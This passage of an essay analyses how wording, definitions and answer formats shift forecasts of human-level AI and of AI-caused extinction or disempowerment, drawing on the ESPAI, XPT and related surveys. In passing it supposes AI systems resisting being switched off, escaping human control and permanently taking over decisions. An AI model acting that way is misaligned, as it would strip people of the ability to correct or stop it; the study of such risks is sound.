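The remaining possibility is a true framing effect, in which the wording alone causes the gap. Researchers would then agree, if they thought about it, that the two questions describe the same event, but the word "occupation" would bring a later date to mind. In that case, neither date would be "the" expert forecast, and the size of the gap would mostly reflect how unsettled researchers' opinions are.

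The ESPAI team also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from the answers and got a median of 19 years to human-level performance, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because the extrapolation covers one area at a time, and AI can't do every task at human level until the slowest area gets there.

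Of these explanations, disruption looks the weakest. The evidence doesn't separate the other three, and they could easily all be at work.

### An experiment that would separate them

A useful experiment would vary each difference between the task and occupation questions separately. The ESPAI team could randomly assign 2,400 respondents to eight versions of the question, 300 to each. The versions would combine the noun (every task or every occupation), the disruption instruction (present or absent) and a warm-up (present or absent). In the warm-up, respondents would estimate dates for four examples, then name the hardest case and estimate its date, using tasks for the task versions and jobs for the occupation versions. Each feature would appear in half of the versions, so each comparison would be between two groups of 1,200 people.

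If the instruction matters, removing it should make the estimated dates later whether the question says "tasks" or "occupations". If the warm-up matters, asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first should move their estimates towards 2116, and letting FAOL respondents skip the warm-up should move theirs towards 2047. Any gap that remains when the questions differ only in the noun comes from the noun.

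Even that would not show whether the gap is a framing effect or reflects a real distinction. That would take a follow-up question to the same people, asking whether machines might one day do every task and still be unable to do some occupation, and for how long. If most say no, and the random groups' estimates are still decades apart, the gap is a framing effect. If most say yes and describe a long interval, the ESPAI has been measuring two different events.

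The team has good reason to keep its existing wording, since identical questions let it track opinion over time. But it can ask new versions alongside the old ones, as it did for two questions in 2023. Adding the disruption instruction for a random half of FAOL respondents would take one sentence.

### The same problem with "AGI"

A date for AGI depends just as much on the definition, and the definitions vary more. In the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that "AGI" began as a term in technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. Writers usually define "transformative AI" by its effect on the world, often on the scale of the industrial revolution, so a date for it includes the time adoption takes, which ESPAI respondents are told to ignore.

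Specialists mix up the definitions too. In its account of the 69-year gap, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes HLMI as a machine able to handle "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey, and Grace and colleagues deliberately chose a stricter definition in 2016. The gap would be much less puzzling under the older wording, since automating most professions is easier than automating all of them.

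Surveys can use the same abbreviation for different milestones. In a public survey by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, HLMI meant AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median as 2030, against 2047 in the ESPAI. The ESPAI's HLMI also includes physical work, so it should come later. But the respondents also differ, and the AI Futures Project describes its respondents' timelines as "fairly aggressive". It is unclear how much of the 17-year gap comes from the definition.

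Expert panels and forecasting sites show a similar contrast for AGI. In spring 2026, the LEAP experts' median was 2050, under a definition limited to non-physical work and with a cap on cost. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about 1,800 people have forecast when someone will announce the first "general AI system". The Longterm Wiki's copy of the page from 15 March 2026 gives September 2032, while its copy from less than three weeks earlier gave April 2033.

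According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the Metaculus question requires one system to pass a Turing test, show robotic skills, and score highly on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and on APPS, a set of programming problems. This is harder to meet than LEAP's definition because it requires a robot, but easier because four tests sample far fewer abilities than all non-physical occupations require, and the summary lists no limit on cost. The forecasters also differ, since LEAP recruits experts and Metaculus users volunteer, so the definitions again explain only some of the 18-year difference.

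*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison. It reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that used a looser definition: machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, but did not have to be cheaper. The respondents' 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 ESPAI sample analysed in the same way, although the looser definition should have produced an earlier date.

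In the same survey, 49 people from the 2016 sample answered the strict ESPAI question again and gave 2076. The strict definition thus produced a date 16 years later than the loose one, as expected. But respondents were not randomly assigned to the two questions, and the group of 49 was small. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that, because of the rewording, much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the ESPAI.

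Different groups of people can give similar dates when asked nearly the same question. A 2017 survey asked AI experts and roboticists a question almost identical to the 2016 HLMI question. Grace and colleagues report medians of 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own respondents.

Some forecasters avoid both tasks and occupations. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was mid-2028, and by August the team's timelines were slightly shorter. Someone could hold both this date and LEAP's 2050, because one is about coding at AI companies and the other is about nearly all office work.

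At the other extreme, a forecast may not define its milestone at all. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades these predictions every year, but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this one has no criteria to grade it against.

### One forecast or two

Adamczewski argues for treating the ESPAI's two questions as one, because their definitions are so close that in principle they should get the same answer. Readers will also remember only one headline figure whatever the researchers publish, and two separate dates let people quote whichever suits them. Adamczewski adds that the ESPAI team already averages the answers given in years with those given in percentages, although these also disagree, so anyone who refuses on principle to average across wordings should publish those separately too.

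Merging answers about "every task" (HLMI) and "every occupation" (FAOL) is not quite like merging answers to "By what year is it 50% likely?" and "How likely is it by that year?" Those two questions concern the same event, but no one has established whether "every task" and "every occupation" do. If they don't, a merged date between 2047 and 2116 doesn't forecast any specific event. The merged date is also affected by the instability of the FAOL answers, which moved by 48 years while the HLMI answers moved by 13. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement.

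The ESPAI team keeps the questions separate partly to check its own results. AI Impacts explains that it asks about some topics in several ways to see whether apparently unimportant choices change the answers, and that it kept every version after finding that they did. Merging the two dates into one would hide that finding from anyone who reads only the headline. Until someone runs the experiment, it is better to quote both dates, each with its definition.

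## Extinction, disempowerment or catastrophe: naming the harm

Researchers who study AI risk have asked about human extinction, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and people permanently losing power over their own future. Some also name a cause or set a deadline. Each choice changes the event, so the estimates should differ. In the ESPAI, however, naming a cause raised the estimates, even though adding a condition can't make an event more likely.

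### Three wordings in the ESPAI

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. In 2023, about half of the people who got this question were asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause this outcome, and about a quarter were asked the same about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The rest got the "future AI advances" wording with the phrase "within the next 100 years", which was new that year.

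| Wording | Wave | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Human extinction caused by AI advances includes extinction that results from people losing control of advanced AI. It also includes extinction by other routes, such as a terrorist group using an obedient AI system to design a weapon that kills everyone. A coherent person therefore can't give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. They also can't give extinction within 100 years a higher probability than extinction at any time.

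The group with the deadline gave a slightly lower mean than the general group, as it should, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In both years, the loss-of-control group gave a higher mean than the general group and twice the median. Its 2023 mean was 3.2 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it is. Respondents round, so 5% and 10% are neighbouring answers, and the median can jump from one to the other when fairly few people change their answer. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control group, the only one with a median of 10%. Naming the cause therefore raised this share by at most about 10 percentage points.

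The inconsistency is again between random groups, not within any one person's answers. But if every researcher would give loss of control a probability no higher than the general event, the group asked about loss of control should have a mean no higher than the other group's, apart from chance. Some researchers must therefore hold views that would produce inconsistent answers if they were asked each version separately. A few might be wildly inconsistent, or a great many might be off by two or three percentage points. Many would presumably notice and correct themselves if they saw both versions side by side.

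A more charitable explanation is that some respondents may have assumed that advanced AI exists and that people can't control it, and then estimated how likely extinction would be. That conditional probability can exceed the unconditional one without contradiction. Explicitly stated conditions also go with higher estimates. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was then 1%, whereas they had given 0.225% for extinction by AI without that assumption. The experts' medians were 6% with the assumption and 2% without it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" was also such a condition, because it excluded futures in which governments step in.

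### Why a named cause can seem more likely

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Most people who read her description judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

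Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. As in the ESPAI, each group saw only one version. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its event was narrower. An invasion provides a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise turn a vague worry into a scenario that AI researchers know well.

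In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such errors. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which Tversky and Koehler call its support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

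Splitting a description into named parts, or "unpacking" it, usually brings more evidence to mind, so "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" seems more likely than "death from an accident". If A₁ and A₂ together cover the same cases as A, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). The inequality allows s(A₁) > s(A), so a part can seem more likely than the whole.

Suppose an AI researcher has 95 units of support for the view that AI will not cause extinction or disempowerment. Asked only whether it will, the researcher thinks of 5 units of support and answers 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%. If the question also mentions loss of control, the researcher remembers arguments about AI systems that resist being switched off, and the support rises to 10. The answer becomes 10 / (10 + 95) = 9.5%, even though the event is narrower.

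If the question unpacks the whole event into loss of control (10 units), deliberate misuse (5) and any other route (4), the answer becomes 19 / (19 + 95) = 16.7%, more than three times the original 5% for the same event. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the researcher lists several ways for things to go well, and this raises the support for a good outcome from 95 to 140, the answer to the bare question falls to 5 / (5 + 140) = 3.4%. The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed both effects on other topics.

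No ESPAI respondent was asked about the whole event in unpacked form, so the survey can't show whether support theory or the conditional reading explains its result. It could help to ask another random group for the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment "through loss of control, misuse or any other route". Support theory predicts higher estimates from this group than from the general group. If these two groups agreed and only the loss-of-control group gave higher estimates, the conditional reading would be more plausible.

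Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that forecasters may give war in the next three years a lower probability than their separate probabilities for each year imply, or give war anywhere a lower probability than their regional ones imply. They recommend practice exercises and checks for logical consistency, which matter more when nobody will know for decades whose forecasts were accurate. They also suggest breaking an unlikely event into a tree of conditional steps. Support theory suggests that a tree with many branches leading to disaster and few leading to safety could by itself raise the estimate, so such trees need some care.

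### A tenth of humanity or nearly all of it

In the XPT, a catastrophe was an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause each. The medians were:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
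| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Asking about catastrophe by 2100 instead of extinction multiplies the experts' median forecast by 4 and the superforecasters' by almost 6. The difference between the two groups is about as large, with the experts' median 6 times higher for catastrophe and 8 times higher for extinction. Mixing up the definitions can therefore make the groups appear to nearly agree, because the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is close to the experts' 3% for extinction.

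The same pattern holds for disasters from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts across all fields gave median probabilities of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

"Catastrophe" means something extreme here. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the XPT, doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but they did so over decades.

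Many XPT teams wrote that they thought extinction so much less likely because killing the last few thousand people would be extremely hard. People live in deserts, on small islands and in forests with no outside contact, and an AI system trying to avoid being switched off would gain little by hunting them down. Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI to kill a billion people. Both estimates can be right because they are about different events.

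### What "disempowerment" adds

The ESPAI's phrase covers futures in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems permanently make the important decisions. In the XPT, such a future would not be extinction, and would be a catastrophe only if a tenth of humanity died on the way. An AI-designed virus that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe in the XPT, but it would not count in the ESPAI if the survivors rebuilt their societies, so neither event contains the other. Summarising the ESPAI result as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

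Every version of the ESPAI question included the disempowerment phrase, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is due to it. The XPT experts' 3% for extinction alone is very weak evidence that the phrase added only a modest amount, because those experts were a much smaller group, had spent months on the question and used a stricter definition. Asking a randomly chosen group of ESPAI respondents about extinction alone would measure the phrase's effect.

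The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT, in April and May 2023, covered harms well short of extinction. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* briefly describes the institute's project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. Eleven "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The institute expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%.

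"Existential catastrophe" had yet another definition here. It meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world run by AI with billions of prosperous people in it would not qualify. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these medians:

| Harm caused by AI | Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
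|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Over 60% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The six outcomes were extinction through misuse, through an AI system's intention or by accident, a halving of the population, and a collapse in average well-being through misuse or through misaligned or faulty AI. (The skeptics' three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

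The concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the skeptics'. For the six outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100, and the two medians were close over a thousand years. Much of the apparent disagreement about "AI risk" was thus about how bad the harm would be and when it would come. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking work by 2100.

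That convergence may partly reflect the question's format, since some of the skeptics' rise from 0.12% to 7.6% could come from seeing six specific outcomes listed. But most of the rise probably reflects the broader definition of harm, since the skeptics gave 4% to a collapse in well-being through misuse alone, an outcome the narrower definition leaves out. The medians are also weak evidence about experts in general, because they come from only 22 people, whom the institute had picked for their disagreement.

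The answers about separate routes to extinction show what coherent ESPAI answers might look like. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that an AI system would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, 3% that AI would cause it by accident and 0.5% that people misusing AI would cause it. The skeptics gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Intention and accident together correspond roughly to loss of control. A researcher who shares the concerned view should therefore give nearly the same answer to the ESPAI's loss-of-control question as to its general question, and one who shares the skeptical view should give about half the general answer. No mix of such researchers would give a higher answer to the loss-of-control question than to the general one.

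Rosenberg and colleagues also asked by what year, if ever, AI would displace humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad. A person can therefore expect AI to run the world and still give a low probability in the ESPAI, because "severe disempowerment" sounds harmful and they expect the change to be helpful.

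### By when

People may not raise their estimates by a sensible amount when a question covers a longer period. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each typed a percentage for the chance of human extinction, from any cause, within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. The medians were 1%, 5% and 20%. Half were asked about the chance that humans will "go extinct" and half about the chance that they will "be wiped out". The wording made no significant difference, so the name given to the harm does not always matter.

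A useful baseline assumes that the risk is constant over time. If the chance of extinction in any 50-year stretch is r, the chance over n stretches is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1%, this gives 2% for 100 years and 9.6% for 500, about half of what people answered. Starting from the 100-year answer of 5% fits better, giving 22.6% over five centuries, close to the median of 20%, and 2.5% over 50 years.

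The 50-year answer is therefore the outlier. Taken literally, the medians imply a 1% risk in the first half-century, 4% in the next and about 2% in each half-century after that. People might expect the danger to peak between 50 and 100 years from now. But to match a constant risk, they would have had to type about 2.5%, and few people use such numbers. In the 50-year question, 34% typed 0, 19% typed 1, and only 5% typed a number between 0 and 1.

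The means were 8%, 16% and 29%. A constant risk of 8% per half-century would give 57% after 500 years, but the lower mean of 29% doesn't necessarily show that respondents were irrational. Someone who already gives 60% for 50 years has little room to go higher, so averaging over people who assume very different constant risks produces a curve that rises more slowly than the 8% figure implies. The medians don't have this problem, because if everyone assumed a constant risk, the person in the middle at 50 years would also be in the middle at 500.

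A constant risk is a poor baseline for AI, because dangerous systems have to exist before they can cause extinction. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, averaged per year, was nearly five times as high for the period after 2050 as for 2030 to 2050, while the experts' estimate fell by about a third. Disagreement is also easier to see over long horizons. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones.

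The 395 Americans answered about all three periods, so they could adjust each answer to fit the others. The ESPAI researchers saw either a 100-year limit or none, and both groups had a median of 5%. The means were 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, which implies that only about a tenth of the total risk lies more than a century away. That makes sense if researchers expect the danger to come with HLMI, which the pooled forecast puts at 2047. It is harder to reconcile with the FAOL forecast of 2116, which implies an almost 50% chance that full automation comes after the 100-year limit. Either most researchers tie the danger to capable machines rather than to automated jobs, or many paid little attention to the limit.

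## Percentages, odds and example risks

Almost every extinction estimate so far has been a percentage. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed members of the public some examples and asked them for odds instead, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

### One sample, two answers

Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most lived in the UK or the US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. The graduates answered some of the tournament's questions in percentages. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

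The institute then surveyed the same sample again, first listing ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, according to the tournament report passage quoted under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Estimates of a catastrophe short of extinction also fell a great deal.

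The median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For AI, the factor was 600,000. The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI has received far more attention, but it is only a factor of 8.

AI's share of the total extinction risk hardly changed. The public's median estimate for extinction by AI was 40% of its median for extinction from any cause in the first survey and 50% in the second. The comparison is rough, but people seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the danger and almost no idea of how large the danger is.

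The factor of 750,000 compares two medians, so a typical person's answer didn't necessarily change by that much. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 type 0%, 10 type 5% and 45 type 20%, which makes the median 5%. Asked for odds, the first 45 write 1 in 20 million, which they had rounded to zero before, and the last 45 write 1 in 5, the same answer as before. If the 10 in the middle now write 1 in 15 million, that becomes the median, although only those 10 have changed their minds. The real answers were probably spread more evenly. Still, when some people see a serious risk and others see practically none, the median can fall a very long way even if most of them don't change their minds.

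The lower figure isn't obviously more sensible. The researcher Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2022 that an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction has about a 1 in 300 million chance of hitting Earth in the next century. A total of 1 in 15 million is only 20 times as high, and it also includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

### What changed between the two questions

Between the two surveys, the institute changed the unit of the answer and added the examples. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and people who get the same question again may suspect that something was wrong with their first answer. The institute did not randomly assign respondents to the two versions, so any or all of these changes could have caused the drop.

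| | No examples | Ten examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

A two-by-two experiment would test the missing combinations of question format and example risks. Researchers could recruit 2,000 new people and randomly assign 500 to each of the four combinations. Each person would answer only once, so repetition could not affect the estimates.

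Effects this large are easier to compare as factors than as percentage points. Suppose the odds format alone lowered the median from 5% to 1 in 2,000, a factor of 100, and the examples alone lowered it to 1 in 20,000, a factor of 1,000. If the two effects were independent, together they would lower the median by a factor of 100,000, to 1 in 2 million. A further drop by a factor of 7.5, to 1 in 15 million, would mean that the format and the examples reinforce each other. If the new group's median were 1 in 2 million, the rest of the original drop probably came from asking the same people again.

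The experiment should also vary which examples people see. A participant in the discussion of the XPT report suggested giving one group rare events as percentages (0.0003% for death by lightning) and another group common events as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a given number on a die, 1 in 100 for death in a car accident). The format and the examples would then push estimates in opposite directions. If the first group gave the lower estimates, the examples would have to be the stronger influence.

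No one seems to have run either version for extinction or AI. In the closest match, *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to estimate the likelihood of ordinary hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". They also tested the effect of showing people a risk ladder, which ranks known risks by size, or a few risks for comparison. The scale strongly affected the estimates, and the added information did not reduce this effect. The comparison risks did affect estimates in another way, mainly by reducing the number of people who grossly overestimated rare events.

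This suggests that the odds format and the examples both contributed to the public's drop. It doesn't show how much each contributed, because statistics exist for ordinary hazards and most people have some experience of them. Persoskie and Downs also found no sign that the comparisons made answers on different scales more consistent, so examples may lower estimates without making them more coherent.

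The institute has since found direct evidence that the list of examples affects people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez that it surveyed the public again with the rarest examples removed, and several respondents gave whichever probability was now the lowest on the list. They may have had no sense of the quantities involved. Or they may have picked the lowest number to mean "extremely unlikely", in which case their answers are weak evidence of any more precise belief.

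### Why small chances come out large in percentages

To give 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent must type 0.00000667. On a 10-centimetre ruler running from 0% to 100%, 5% is half a centimetre from the 0% mark, and 1 in 15 million is about seven millionths of a millimetre from it. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but wildly unlikely will probably type 1, because it looks like the smallest number above 0. Few of the Americans surveyed in 2018 typed anything between 0 and 1. In a "1 in X" format, respondents can give a tiny probability by typing a large whole number, and "one in a million" is an everyday phrase.

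Round numbers are also much further apart in odds than in percentages, so rounding can change an answer much more when it is given as odds. For example, 1%, 5% and 10% span a factor of ten, while one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a million span a factor of ten thousand.

On ordinary questions, rounding forecasts loses information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that they became less accurate when rounded to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The difference between a forecast of 65% and one of 70% may therefore reflect real knowledge. There is far less evidence on whether the same is true of the difference between 0.001% and 0.002%.

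In a 1999 paper, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined why so many people answer "50" when a survey leaves them to supply their own percentage. Many of them seem to have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and to mean that they don't know, rather than to be giving a probability. Such answers affect means far more than medians. If 90 people give extinction an average chance of 2% and 10 others write 50% because they don't know, the mean rises to 6.8%. Showing people a scale from 0 to 100 reduces the number of answers at 0, 50 and 100, especially among people who find numbers difficult.

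People also choose numbers for how they sound. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then, in Karger's retelling, suggested about 15%. The same probability can sound different in different formats. One commenter on the XPT report thought that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate of extinction risk, while one in a thousand sounds like a high one.

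Medical research gives this some support. According to *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, patients judge a risk to be higher when it is written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger, a person who wants to convey that extinction is very unlikely has to choose a bigger X, which fits the direction of the public's drop. But these experiments measure how large a stated risk feels, so they can't show by how many factors of ten the format shifts estimates that people supply themselves.

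No single format is always the easiest to understand. Some psychologists have argued that people grasp frequencies, such as "10 times out of 100", more easily than probabilities. But the 2014 review *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* cites a 2009 experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability. It also covers experiments in which the choice between the two formats mattered much less than whether the forecast matched the decision people had to make.

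Survey designers can also offer a logarithmic scale, which gives every factor of ten the same space, so the step from 10% to 1% is as wide as the step from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. Some health surveys combine the two kinds, with an ordinary line from 0% to 100% and a magnifying glass over the bottom end that spreads out the range below 1%. These scales let people express small chances without counting zeros. But a scale that runs down to 1 in a billion also hints that this is a reasonable answer, much as a list of rare events does. Replying to the institute's plans for further research, Stan Pinsent proposed asking first for the right factor of ten (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say) and then for a number within it. That might reduce the hint if the first question offered a wide enough range, though nobody has shown that it would.

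### Whether experts and superforecasters are affected

If AI experts' estimates shifted as much as the public's did, headline figures such as the ESPAI's 5% would mean little. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion of the XPT report, thought this unlikely. Most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, so the question was less likely to shape their answers. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and should be harder to mislead with a change of units.

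Another participant agreed that the effect would be smaller but pointed out that 750,000 is such a large factor that the superforecasters' estimates could fall by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, and the staff member would still be right. The median expert might then be known for odds of 1 in 50,000 that AI causes extinction, instead of 2% or 3%.

Both groups' XPT medians for extinction by AI by 2030 show that they are willing to enter very small percentages. Their much higher figures for 2100 were therefore not simply the lowest numbers that seemed natural to them. They could still have given different answers after seeing a list of examples.

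Expertise probably offers some protection against anchoring. In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE*, Clausen and Welsh found a correlation of 0.27 between 62 people's estimates and the numbers they had seen beforehand, and the influence was weaker among those with more expertise. The influence disappeared when people used a tool to make a series of more-or-less judgments instead of giving a figure. But expertise may offer less protection in forecasts of human extinction, because it usually comes with feedback, and nobody has had feedback on those forecasts.

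Superforecasters' accuracy on rare events is not well established. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting research against Nassim Taleb and colleagues, acknowledges that the research's successes came on questions where forecasters put the chance between about 10% and 90%. Karger and colleagues also accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

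The spread of answers within each group, though much of it is surely real disagreement, also gives some reason to doubt that people hold precise beliefs that any sensible question would bring out. XPT participants predicted one another's forecasts as well as making their own, and the institute ranked them by how well they predicted others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy's analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, reports the results for extinction from any cause by 2100. Superforecasters in the best fifth put it at 0.4% and those in the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best and worst fifths differed by factors of about 17 and 29, though all participants had four months to think and answered in the same format.

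*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines four of the tournament's questions, on extinction from any cause, from AI, from nuclear war and from natural causes other than disease. Between 3% and 6% of the answers to each question were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. Superforecasters should not be that certain, so they presumably meant a very small probability. The "1 in X" format does not allow zero, so these participants would have had to give a positive number, but we don't know what they would have chosen. Among the answers above zero, one in twenty put the yearly risk of extinction by AI at about 1 in 80 million or less, which adds up to roughly 1 in a million by 2100.

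The staff member's argument is fairly convincing for the XPT participants, who spent months on the questions. It is weaker for the ESPAI, a short survey in which the median answer was 5% even among respondents who had thought little about the subject. The public's first answer to a similar question was also in this range. In the 2024 interview, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

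### Testing people on small probabilities

Waiting to see what happens is of little use for checking estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each of them a 1 in a million chance. Even if the first forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), which would make the second look more accurate. It takes about 300 such events to bring that chance down to 5%. Telling 1 in a million from 1 in a billion in the same way would take about three million events.

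People tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight, so asking may itself distort the answer. Morris (2023), writing with the institute, set out a plan to address this in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The institute intended to test whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. It also planned to try comparative questions, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

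Real causes of death can serve as test questions too, because statistics exist for them and few people know the figures. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Karger said the true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000.

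The lightning example raised the estimate for bee stings and brought it closer to the truth, while the examples in the public survey lowered estimates. Lightning is a useful comparison for bee stings because both kill a few people every year under familiar conditions, but it is hard to see how it helps estimate the chance that AI kills everyone. Examples may therefore improve estimates of ordinary rare events but only anchor estimates of extinction, so the bee-sting result doesn't settle which of the public's two answers was better.

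Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, leads a large experiment on these methods. Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking about unlikely events were producing more accurate answers than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not hold up.

### What the two answers mean for a decision

Suppose a $10 billion government programme would cut the chance of human extinction by 2100 by a tenth, whatever that chance is. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the public's two median estimates of that chance lead to very different results.

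| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million | $250 |
| 1 in 15 million | 533 | 53 | $188 million |

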